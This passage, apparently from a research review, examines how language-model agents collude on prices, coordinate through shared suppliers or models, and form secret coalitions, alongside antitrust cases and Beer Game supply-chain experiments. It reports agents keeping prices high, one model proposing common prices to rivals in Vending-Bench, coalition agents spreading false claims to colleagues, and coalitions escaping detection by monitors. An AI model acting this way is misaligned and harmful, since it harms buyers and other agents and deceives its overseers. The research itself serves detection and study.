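The Claude markets settled within 10 to 15 rounds, so a market of four can reach a high price quickly. The GPT-5 nano sellers earned less than the Nash profit because they charged too much and drove customers away. Judged by profit alone, these sellers would have seemed to be competing, but buyers were worse off than under a monopoly.

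Averaged over all combinations, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Lee attributes the differences mainly to opening prices. Gemini sellers always started at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices fell during the first 30 rounds, then both models largely stopped changing them, so a market that started higher tended to stay higher. For example, pairing two Gemini sellers with two DeepSeek sellers raised the share of extra profit to 73 percent, from 24 percent for DeepSeek alone. However, the evidence for any single combination is weak, because none of the effects of mixing remained significant under Lee's main statistical test after a correction for the number of comparisons.

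When Gemini sellers competed with DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers kept their prices higher but earned less. They charged 1.85 on average, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79. The lower price attracted enough customers for each DeepSeek seller to earn more than a Gemini seller, and the difference was about 28 percent of the extra profit available.

### What the agents see

The same language model can collude or compete depending on how a firm sets it up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a more competitive market, where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Theory predicts prices close to cost, and most of the conventional learning algorithms tested in the paper reached prices near that level.

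The researchers compared two ways of using a language model to set prices. In one, the agent set a price every round after reading the full recent record, including its rival's prices. In the other, it made a new plan only every 25 or 50 rounds, from a summary of its own results. The plan gave a probability for each price on a list, and a program drew prices using those probabilities until the next update. Each agent was paired with a copy of itself. Buyers kept 15 percent of the total gains from trade with the first type of agent and 95 percent with the second.

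To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Switching from a single price to a set of probabilities left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full record with a summary, cut the gap between the price and the Nash level by about half. With all the changes together, prices were only 13 percent of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level. Each version had only five runs, and their results varied widely, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

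Hiding a rival's prices doesn't always restore competition. In one run of the winner-takes-all market, an agent with the full record competed against one that could see only its own results. The first repeatedly raised its price towards the ceiling of 0.36, and the second learned from its sales that it could charge more. The market price averaged 0.26, about twice the competitive level, and the agent with less information earned 71 percent of the profit. In a similar run where both could see prices, the market price averaged 0.356.

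These mixed markets used Gemini 3 Flash, with only one run per arrangement, so the results are unreliable. For example, in two markets of identical agents with the full record, the one with four agents ended at the price ceiling, while the one with three cycled repeatedly between high and low prices. Each was run only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Whether anyone would punish a price cut

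Abada and Lambin (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* that learning programs may charge too much simply because they have not experimented enough. Suppose a program cuts its price in a round when its rival happens to try an even lower one. The cut earns little, so the program lowers its estimate of how profitable that price is. If it then stops experimenting, it may never learn that the same cut would be profitable against the rival's usual price.

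Under this explanation, sellers keep prices high without needing threats, because they have failed to learn how to compete. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) support this with their finding that prices depend heavily on whether a program also learns from estimates of what it would have earned at prices it did not charge.

Tran and Yu designed a test to tell the two explanations apart. They copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compare what its rival does in the copy and in the original. A seller that maximizes only its current profit also responds to a cut, by 29 to 44 percent of the cut's size. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than that and makes the cut unprofitable.

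Earlier, Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's price from the round before, and took this as a sign of reward and punishment. In their test, Tran and Yu found the same pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, when it was told to consider only the current round. Such an agent has no reason to punish its rival, so the pattern does not show that agents are punishing each other.

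Of the nine language-model agents tested in the pricing market without extra training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. Most of the other models seemed to follow rules of thumb tied to the numbers in the prompt. In one set of tests, multiplying every amount of money by ten, which should make no difference, changed how collusive six of seven agents appeared.

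Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of scripted rival. One copied the model's last price, and the other kept undercutting it. After training, each version played against a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit. When one seller cut its price by 10 percent, it met no response and gained in the pair trained against the copying rival, but in the pair trained against the undercutter, the other seller matched the cut and the first seller lost. Prices and profits alone would not have distinguished the two pairs. This enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs, however, and failed against cuts of up to 5 percent.

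Their clearest case of an apparent cartel without enforcement is a simulated financial market in which traders who know what an asset is worth choose what quantity to order. Large orders move the price against all of them, so they can earn more by jointly ordering less, much like Cournot sellers. Q-learning programs cut their orders most of the way from the Nash level to the cartel level and gained a little under half of the extra profit available. But when one program traded more, the others did not react, and the extra trading was profitable. Programs that ignored the future, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, held back even more. Random movements in the market had made large orders look less profitable than they were, and the programs had stopped trying them.

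Lee's data support the same conclusion. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their prices in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 percent. If three rivals stay at the monopoly price of 2.05, a seller that cuts to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. Rivals that seldom retaliate leave that gain available, so the high price seems to last mainly because few sellers try a large cut. However, these percentages include undercuts as small as one cent, and the sellers might have reacted more strongly to a large one.

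However, Q-learning programs punish price cuts in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, including in Tran and Yu's own replication. Their test could also miss strategies that punish only large or repeated cuts. Economists still disagree about how much a program's response to a forced price cut can prove.

Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should concentrate on whether prices are high, because high prices harm buyers and nobody can fully explain how a language model reaches its decisions. This is reasonable for measuring the harm, but the cause of the high prices matters when choosing a remedy. If the sellers have failed to learn, a newcomer can take their customers by charging less. But if they punish price cuts, the newcomer may face a price war, and a regulator would have to stop the punishment.

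### Simulated electricity auctions

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou applied similar tests to a more realistic market. Four generators offered to supply electricity over a network whose power lines had limited capacity, and a standard procedure selected the cheapest offers that the lines could carry. The generators could produce 157 megawatts in total, while demand was between 66 and 96, so there was no overall shortage. Demand did not fall when prices rose. The main way to profit was to ask for much more than the electricity cost to produce, which resembles economic withholding.

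Each generator used a reinforcement-learning program, which improves its offers by trial and error. The researchers trained the programs in 18 versions of the market that differed in demand, how much the generators' costs varied, and whether the network limits applied. Prices rose modestly above the competitive level without network limits and much more with them. A generator behind a congested line can charge more without colluding because distant rivals cannot replace its output.

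The researchers then forced one generator to compete aggressively in each of the three most suspicious cases. In two of them, rivals lowered their offers, which reduced that generator's profit, and later returned to their old behaviour. In the third, rivals did not respond this way, and the researchers attributed the high price to the network.

The researchers also retrained the programs with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. This eliminated the punishment in the two cases where it had occurred, but the generators' offers were not consistently lower. The network therefore probably accounted for part of the high price in those cases too, and it is unclear how much the threat of punishment added.

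The result of two out of three does not show how common the behaviour is, because the researchers selected cases that already looked collusive. The programs also had help that real competitors would not have, because the part of the system that judged their decisions during training could use information about the whole market. After training, each program bid alone.

### From simulations to real sellers

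Most of the models in these experiments are small, cheap or outdated, and it isn't clear whether stronger ones would collude more. GPT-5.2 was the only untrained model to punish price cuts in Tran and Yu's pricing market. But in their financial market, the newer GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly the Nash equilibrium amount.

The simulated markets are much simpler than real ones. In most of the pricing experiments, two to five firms with identical costs face demand that never changes. They hold no stock, never run out of goods, and seldom face a new competitor. Stable demand makes it easier for sellers to notice a rival's price cut and to settle on a common price. Real firms also employ people who can overrule the software, but few of the experiments include anyone in that role.

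Keppo and colleagues say there is little public data on firms using language models to set prices because the practice is so new. They mention Delta Air Lines' announcement that it uses generative AI for some of its domestic fares, and a small shop where Anthropic let Claude set prices. Neither example is evidence of collusion. For the German petrol stations with older pricing software, Lee found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had, which is consistent with tacit collusion.

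Real agents may also be able to write to their rivals, which agents in the pricing experiments could not do. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its competitors in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. This was an attempt at explicit collusion, which competition authorities would recognise far more easily than collusion without communication.

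An offer like this has little lasting effect unless the others accept it and keep to it. When Tran and Yu let agents running Qwen3-8B send one message per round in the financial market, 79 to 84 percent of the messages proposed acting together. No agent threatened to punish cheating, and when one cheated, the others did not respond.

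## Coordination through a shared software supplier, a common model or a secret coalition

Competitors can coordinate by taking advice from the same software supplier. They then do not have to write to one another, which would leave evidence of a deal, or guess what their rivals will do next by watching their prices. Agents can also coordinate because they run on the same model, or because a few members of a cooperative group secretly pursue a different goal. None of these routes requires an open agreement among all the parties, and some require no bad intentions.

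### One adviser for competing sellers

In the Cournot example, firms A and B earn the highest combined profit when each makes 30 units. Suppose both hire the same adviser, give it their figures and follow its recommendations. An adviser that tries to raise its clients' total profit will tell each to make 30, and the firms will reach the cartel outcome without contacting each other. An adviser working only for A would tell A to make 45 if it expected B to make 30. Each firm could still gain by ignoring the shared advice, so the arrangement lasts only if both follow the advice by default or can find out when the other departs from it.

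The US Department of Justice accused the software company RealPage of helping landlords in a similar way. As WilmerHale explains in *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), RealPage's tool collects rent data from leases and uses an algorithm to recommend rents to subscribers. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. The larger that share, the fewer other apartments are available to a tenant who refuses a high rent.

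A landlord who leaves an apartment empty rather than accept less than the recommended rent is withholding supply, much like a power producer that offers electricity at a price nobody will pay. But higher rents alone do not show that landlords left more apartments empty.

The Department and RealPage reached a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). It bars RealPage from using competitors' pricing information when the software makes a recommendation, but RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. A group of states is still pursuing its own case, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In October 2026, another federal judge gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million with renters who had accused dozens of landlords of fixing rents through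 the software (Monterose, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*, 2026). These settlements do not establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much.

### Agri Stats and the supply of meat

The case against Agri Stats, an Indiana data company, concerned output as well as prices. The government's complaint, in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), says that chicken, pork and turkey processors let Agri Stats download figures directly from their accounts. It says the company checked the figures, converted them to common measures and sent back reports on the processors' prices, costs, stocks and production. This method did not depend on AI. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* puts the participating processors' share of US sales at more than 90 percent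 for chicken, 80 percent for pork and 90 percent for turkey.

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains how such reports can weaken competition. A firm that expects its rivals to notice and match a price cut has less reason to make one, even without a cartel. The reports also help members of an existing cartel find out who is cheating. Weekly reports contained figures only 6 to 13 days old, and some product categories had as few as two participating processors. With only two, each could largely work out the other's price from the average and its own price.

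Agri Stats required processors to supply complete data for all their plants, and it audited the data. The audits gave sellers reliable information about one another, but Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to grocery stores and restaurants. Who benefits from an audit therefore depends on who sees the results. In the five-supplier forecasting scheme, an audit of stock would have protected the buyers.

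The complaint also quotes a common saying at Agri Stats, "you cannot produce your way to the top", and a Smithfield executive who summed up Agri Stats' advice as "Just raise your price." Some processors based executives' bonuses on how their profit margins compared with those of rivals, which rewards a high price more than extra sales.

In 2009, the chief executive of Sanderson Farms, a chicken producer, told investors that it made no sense to increase production, citing information from Agri Stats that "nobody's going to ramp up". In the one-round Cournot model, a firm that learns its rivals are holding back should produce more. Holding back because rivals are doing so looks more like coordination, but it is not conclusive, since weak demand would give every producer its own reason not to expand.

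Marc Rysman, an economist who worked for the government side, provided the statistical evidence. In a competitive market, unusually low prices should rise about as often as unusually high ones fall. Rysman found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices on products that Agri Stats showed as underpriced as they were to lower them on products it showed as overpriced. He also found that, after allowing for other influences, pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent when the reports stopped. Bacon prices rose by more than 20 percent after Agri Stats began reporting on bacon, and fell by about 8.6 percent after it stopped.

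No trial tested these estimates. The pork and turkey reports stopped in late 2019, shortly before the pandemic disrupted meat plants, so the effects of the two events may have been hard to separate. The bacon result is somewhat stronger because prices moved in opposite directions when the reports started and when they ended. The Department also says that processors used the reports to keep output below competitive levels in all three markets, but Rysman's price estimates do not show how much meat the processors held back.

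### How the Agri Stats cases ended

Judges disagreed about whether the evidence against Agri Stats was strong enough for a trial. In the private lawsuit *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (N.D. Ill., 2023), a federal court ruled for the company without a trial but refused to do the same for Tyson, Pilgrim's Pride and other producers. Consumers appealed, then agreed to drop the appeal in return for changes to the company's reports, according to Law360's *Agri Stats' Price-Fix Settlement Receives Chicken Judge's OK* (2026).

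A federal judge in Minnesota took a different view in a private case about pork, as Bloomberg Law's *Agri Stats, Pork Producers Blocked From Ending Price-Fixing Case* (2025) reports. In February 2026, the same judge refused to end the government's case because "numerous fact issues remain", according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026).

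The government and six states proposed a settlement that May, and the court gave it final approval in September (Clough, *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*, 2026). Agri Stats made no admission and agreed to pay the states $350,000 (Mondaq, *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant*).

Agri Stats must stop issuing its sales reports, replace most figures on individual companies and plants with averages, and offer buyers most of its remaining reports. Data on production decisions must be at least 90 days old. An independent monitor will check compliance for up to seven years.

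The delay alone would do little to stop the firms in the two-firm Cournot example from restricting output. If cheating stays hidden until *k* rounds have passed, they can sustain the restriction only if δ is at least (9/17)^(1/*k*). Suppose they set output every week and learn of cheating after 13 weeks. The threshold then rises from 0.53 to about 0.95. But a firm that discounts profit by 2 percent a quarter has a weekly δ of about 0.998, so it would still find the restriction worthwhile.

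Averages make it harder to identify a cheater, but firms using the trigger strategy only need to notice when total output has risen. In a real market, they would also have to distinguish cheating from an ordinary change in production, which is harder with old averages. Some averages may still be based on just three processors, one of which may supply up to 70 percent of the data, in which case its decisions would dominate the figure.

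The reports that buyers can now purchase may help a grocery chain judge its suppliers' costs when it negotiates, but they will not show whether the chain pays more than other buyers. In Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'*, the antitrust lawyer Basel Musharbash argues that the settlement "legalizes meat price-fixing" as long as large retailers and distributors can take part. Agri Stats denied all the allegations, and in AP's *Trump administration settles meatpacking antitrust case in bid to bring down* (2026), the company's president credits its data with making the chicken industry more efficient.

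Coordination through a shared supplier counts as an attack only if somebody deliberately uses the supplier to restrict competition. The supplier could do this alone by designing recommendations that raise all its clients' prices. Clients could also do it by handing over data on the understanding that their rivals will do the same and compete less. The complaint alleges that Agri Stats promised Tyson it would bring in two competitors, JBS and Hormel, to persuade Tyson to share data for all its pork plants. A seller that buys a tool for convenience and follows its advice can contribute to the same high prices without intending to restrict competition, whether or not a court would find an agreement.

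### Agents that run on the same model

Sellers that share no data can still act alike if their agents run on the same language model. In Lee's pricing experiment, all the Gemini sellers opened at the same price, and all the Claude sellers opened at another. None had yet seen a rival's price, so the matching prices came from the model and the instructions they shared.

Buyers' agents can create a shortage in the same way. Suppose agents for ten factories each order 10 units of a part every week from a distributor with 120 in stock. Then a false report spreads that the part's maker is about to close, and any agent that accepts the report orders 15 units instead. If two agents accept it, orders total 110 and the distributor can fill them all. If all ten run on a model that accepts it, orders total 150 and the distributor is 30 units short. If five of them run on a different model that rejects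 the report, orders total 125 and the shortage is only 5 units.

Shared mistakes also reduce the benefit of asking many agents. Suppose each agent's estimate of supply has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10,000 units. If *n* agents average their estimates and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical error of the average is

10,000 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that every agent makes the same error.

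| Correlation between errors | Typical error, 5 agents | Typical error, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 7,700 | 7,100 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Averaging estimates from 100 agents instead of 5 removes most of the remaining error if the agents' errors are unrelated, but barely helps if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Using the median would not solve the problem either, because a shared mistake shifts the median too.

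Correlated error and collusion persist for different reasons. Each factory's agent would order 15 units even if it were the only buyer, and a believable correction would bring its order back down. Colluding sellers hold back because they expect the others to do so, and they profit from it. To tell the two apart, an investigator could give the same signal to one agent alone. If it reacts as it did in the group, the model probably explains the behaviour. If it reacts differently, the other agents probably influenced it. Even without collusion, buyers may pay as much as they would to a cartel if copies of a model all open at a high price and seldom cut it.

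Using different models helps against a false signal only if the models make different mistakes. Mixing models did not reliably lower prices in the experiments with AI sellers, but every seller had accurate data, so the results are weak evidence of how different models would respond to a false report.

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) include herding by trading agents among the risks of a future electricity grid. They identified this risk by constructing a scenario, which can show how herding might arise but not how common it would be.

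A common model can cause a shortage even if no member of the group intends one. The shortage is the result of an attack if somebody plants a false report to influence the agents or tampers with the model they share. Such an attacker may not control any member, so a rule that tolerates a fixed number of dishonest members would offer no protection.

### Measuring the harm from a secret coalition

The members of a cooperative group are all supposed to serve one goal, so an auditor can compare what they achieve with what they could have achieved. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to measure collusion. It defines the group's overall regret as the highest total reward the group could have earned minus the total it did earn. If nobody can calculate the highest total, the total the same group earns when working normally can take its place.

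Suppose four agents divide up a software team's tasks. The best division gives each of them 10 points, for a total of 40. Agents A and B secretly work together and take the tasks that suit them best. They also create artificial scarcity on a small scale by misleading C and D into thinking that a valuable task is taken when it is still free.

| Agent | Points earned | Most it could have earned by changing only its own task | Regret |
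|---|---|---|---|
| A (in the coalition) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| B (in the coalition) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The group earns 34 points, so its overall regret is 6. Nakamura and colleagues also calculate each agent's regret, shown in the last column, to see who bears the loss. The coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition's, which here is 2 − 0 = 2.

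The coalition advantage can be zero even when a coalition harms other agents. If A and B had left no valuable task free, C and D could not have done better by switching, and all four individual regrets would be zero. The coalition advantage would then also be zero, even though C and D would still earn half of what they would have earned under the best division. Overall regret would still be 6, but honest agents who coordinate badly can also produce a high overall regret.

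### Private channels between cooperative agents

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents in a group a private channel but no instruction to collude, and compared these groups with groups that had only a public channel. The coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested. The researchers call this unprompted collusion, but the count alone is weak evidence. If the channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to show a rise or a fall, at least 11 of 19 would show a rise about one time in three.

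The private channel also let the two agents exchange more information, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. A pair could come out ahead by using the channel to avoid duplicating each other's work, without meaning to harm anyone. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. Chance alone would produce a count that high about one time in 100.

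Another language model, GPT-5.4, read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. Scores rose by at least one point in 15 of the 19 models when the pair had the instruction to favour each other, but in only 2 without it. However, models with higher scores did not tend to gain more. Some agents planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages.

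A coalition's power depended heavily on its members' roles. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources could serve themselves while overall regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed between 0.04 and 0.09. This was about the same as in normal operation, so a manager who looked only at the hospital's total performance would have noticed nothing. When such a coalition instead tried to damage the hospital, even though this harmed its own members, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. Coalitions of only ordinary departments were less effective because they controlled fewer resources.

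The damage from false claims was not always proportional to how far they spread. In a scheduling task, several agents repeated a false claim that one colleague was unavailable all week. The more agents repeated it, the more the rest of the group believed it, but the number of agents repeating it had less effect on the group's total reward. When each dishonest agent targeted a different colleague, the false claims spread less but reduced the total reward more.

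Most of these experiments used copies of one model and tasks with only one round of decisions. The researchers also knew which agents might form a coalition, whereas an auditor of a real system would first have to find them. As a real-world example, Nakamura and colleagues cite a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, published an investigation of how the agents involved behaved and collaborated.

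### A larger coalition in a simulated marketplace

In Ren and colleagues' simulated marketplace, the coalition was much larger, making up a tenth of all agents. Its members acted as buyers or sellers to promote fraudulent products or harm competitors. The researchers measured the damage by the malicious sellers' sales and profits, counting only purchases by ordinary agents so the coalition could not improve its results by buying from itself. Leaderless coalitions had higher sales and profits than those with leaders. Members also shared what they had learned from earlier attempts, and coalitions did less harm without this exchange.

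Halfway through the simulation, the platform put warnings on everything the malicious agents had posted, and the fraudulent sellers' profits stopped growing. But this test assumed that the platform could identify every malicious item. In another test, a GPT-4 monitor looked for malicious agents and banned them. Its accuracy fell from 94.7 percent at the second check to 91.3 percent at the tenth, as the remaining agents adapted. Even 94.7 percent is less impressive than it seems, because a monitor that flagged nobody would have been right about 90 percent of the agents at the start.

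The malicious sellers profited by winning sales dishonestly, and the experiment did not test whether a coalition could create a shortage by withholding goods. The products and fraudulent behaviour came from synthetic data, so the size of the profits is weak evidence of what such sellers would earn in real marketplaces.

A secret coalition counts as an attack only if at least two members deliberately work against the group's goal or somebody directs them to. Ren and colleagues gave their agents the harmful goal themselves; in a real marketplace, the attacker would be whoever did so. The pairs in Colosseum that had a private channel but no instruction to collude are harder to classify. Nakamura and colleagues infer collusion from behaviour, so they cannot tell from a higher coalition advantage whether the two agents meant to gain at the others' expense or simply coordinated better.

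## Shortages made inside a supply chain

Firms in a supply chain react to one another's orders, and these reactions can turn a small rise in demand into a large shortage, followed by a glut. This can happen even when no seller withholds goods and no agents have formed a coalition. Researchers have studied the effect with human players for decades and have recently repeated the standard experiment with language models.

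### How a small rise in demand grows

Suppose beer passes from a factory to a distributor, a wholesaler and finally a retailer. Orders travel the other way, and each firm sees only the orders it receives. Customers have long bought 100 cases a week, and every firm starts the week with 100 cases in stock. At the end of the week, each firm orders enough to replace what customers asked for and to hold one week's demand in stock, using the latest week as its forecast. Its order is therefore

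this week's demand + (this week's demand − last week's demand)

The table shows what happens when customers start buying 105 cases a week and each order reaches the next firm within the week.

| Week | Customers want | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
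| 3 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 110 | 140 |
| 4 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 100 |
| 5 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |

In week 1, the retailer is 5 cases short. The factory has 100 cases and receives an order for 140, so it is 40 short. A week later, the factory has almost no work.

Delays make the swings larger. If deliveries took a week longer, each firm would need two weeks' demand in stock or on the way, so it would add the change in demand to its order twice. The first jump would then triple at every stage instead of doubling, and the factory would start making 505 cases in week 1.

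This is the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than sales and the swings grow from the retailer to the factory. Procter & Gamble used the name after its managers noticed that babies used nappies at a steady rate while distributors' orders for Pampers swung widely, and the company's own orders for materials swung even more. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), by Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang, tells this story and names four causes. Firms revise their forecasts when orders change, as in the example, batch their orders, stock up when prices are low, and order more than they need when they expect a shortage.

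Batching can make a supplier's orders uneven even when sales are steady. If ten shops each sell one unit every working day and all order on Monday, their supplier gets orders for 50 units that day and nothing until the next week. If two shops order each day instead, the supplier gets orders for 10 units every working day.

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, proved that forecasting alone can produce the effect, even when a retailer makes no mistakes. In their model, demand in one period depends partly on demand in the period before:

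demand = *d* + ρ × previous demand + random shock

The constant *d* is fixed, and ρ measures how long a change in demand lasts. If goods arrive *v* periods after the retailer orders them, the variance of its orders divided by the variance of its sales works out as

1 + 2ρ × (1 − ρ^(*v* + 1)) × (1 − ρ^(*v* + 2)) / (1 − ρ)

| Delivery delay in periods | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
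| 0 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.31 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.82 | 4.18 |

When ρ is 0, this week's sales don't help predict next week's. The best policy is then to reorder exactly what customers bought, and the swings do not grow.

### The Beer Game

The Beer Game, which dates from the 1960s, is the standard simulation of this problem. Four players run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Their only decision each week is how much to order from the next firm up or, for the factory, how much to brew. They pay for every case in stock and usually more for every case they owe. The players cannot talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a version that lasts 48 weeks, in which each firm starts with 12 kegs, with 4 more at each step of the pipeline.

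Human players reliably produce the bullwhip effect, but researchers disagree about why. Sterman (1989) argued that players mistakenly reorder beer because they forget what they have ordered but not yet received. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang accept that this happens, but argue that players who know little about demand also have good reason to treat a large order as a sign that more large orders will follow. Training the players should help if Sterman is right, but if the cause is rational forecasting, the firms need shorter delays or direct access to the retailer's sales figures.

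### Why buyers order more than they need

Shortages give buyers another reason to inflate their orders. Suppose a supplier has 100 units and two buyers need 60 each. If the supplier divides its stock in proportion to orders and both buyers order what they need, each gets 50. If one orders 120 while the other orders 60, the first gets 66.7 units and the second gets 33.3.

The first buyer now has more than it needs. An order of 90 would have brought it exactly 60 units and left its rival with 40. The rival could then get 60 by ordering 135, and the first buyer could respond by ordering 202.5. Each buyer does best by ordering one and a half times as much as the other, so no pair of orders satisfies both. After these three increases, the supplier holds orders for 337.5 units, which is 237.5 more than it can supply, although the buyers need only 20 more. The buyers have made no agreement, and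 if their orders end up equal, each still gets 50.

In practice, buyers limit their orders because the shortage may not happen, and they would then have to take everything they ordered. Suppose the supplier is equally likely to have only 100 units or enough to fill every order. Each unit a buyer is short costs it 4, and each unsold unit costs it 1.

| Orders | Units received if supply is short | Unsold units if supply is ample | Expected cost to each buyer |
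|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 | 20 and 20 |
| 90 and 60 | 60 and 40 | 30 and 0 | 15 and 40 |
| 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |

The last row is the Nash equilibrium. Both buyers inflate their orders by two-thirds, which doubles their costs and gets neither an extra unit in a shortage. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang call this a rationing game. They proved that, with any number of identical retailers, each orders at least as much as it would if supply were certain. In a longer chain, wholesalers inflate their orders to the manufacturer, and retailers inflate theirs too if they fear the wholesalers will run out.

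Buyers have long inflated their orders when supply is short. In a 1924 passage reprinted in *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply*, Mitchell described retailers who wanted 90 units but ordered 100, because manufacturers had been filling only part of each order. In the 1990s, Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer and could not tell how many of the resulting orders reflected real demand. Many resellers cancelled their orders once the rationing ended, and *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* puts the cost of excess stock and unneeded capacity in the millions of dollars. Expecting a shortage can be enough to inflate orders. In October 1994, retailers increased their orders for IBM's Aptiva computer because they guessed that it would run out before Christmas.

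These cases are anecdotes, and better data suggest a smaller effect. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* analysed transactions for 3,251 products over 1,370 days in a chain of 73 stores with one supplier. When goods became scarce at the supplier, the stores rushed to stock up. This rush raised the study's measures of the bullwhip effect by 6 to 19 percent, so most of the effect in this chain had other causes.

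If a supplier divides scarce goods according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers, buyers gain nothing by inflating their orders. Two buyers with equal past sales would each get 50 units, whatever they ordered.

### Language models in the Beer Game

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, replaced the four players with language models. Some teams ran on DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1, others on the stronger reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5. Customer demand in each of the 20 periods was a new random whole number from 0 to 8. The researchers ran every arrangement 32 times. Orders became more variable along the chain in all four kinds of team, with reported variance increases of 74 to 82 percent.

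In this version of the game ρ is 0, so forecasting gives a rational player no reason to amplify orders. The players also face no price changes and no rivals for their supplier's stock. The models were therefore making a mistake, and the researchers found that, as Sterman had described, their orders took too little account of goods already on the way. A simple formula that subtracted those goods from each order produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect.

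Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models behaved far more steadily than people, but in a typical game the difference was small. The median order variance was 19 for DeepSeek-V3 teams and 23 for GPT-4.1 teams, compared with 20 and 31 for human players at two American universities. The averages differ much more, at 39 and 58 for the models and 8,434 and 1,148 for the people, because a few extreme games dominate the human averages. The variance of customer demand was only about 6.7.

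The researchers then put one reasoning model into a team of weaker ones. As wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer, the stronger agent lowered its own costs but raised the chain's total cost above that of a team without one. A stronger retailer helped somewhat, perhaps because only the retailer saw real demand. Stronger agents in the other positions were reasoning from orders that the firms below them had already distorted. Jiang and colleagues describe the agents as self-interested, but the game gave each agent the goal of minimising its own cost. The result is evidence that such a goal can harm the chain, not that the models are selfish by nature.

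A firm that upgrades only its own purchasing agent could therefore make supply less stable for everyone else while its own accounts improve. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, found a related pattern when they varied agents' autonomy in a Beer Game. More autonomy benefited firms near the factory and harmed those near the customer, though the overall link between autonomy and cost was weak.

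### Good averages and bad runs

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents perform the same way each time. It ran a 25-week Beer Game 30 times with each model, with the same customer demand and instructions.

| Model running all four firms | Average total cost | Most expensive run | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
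|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

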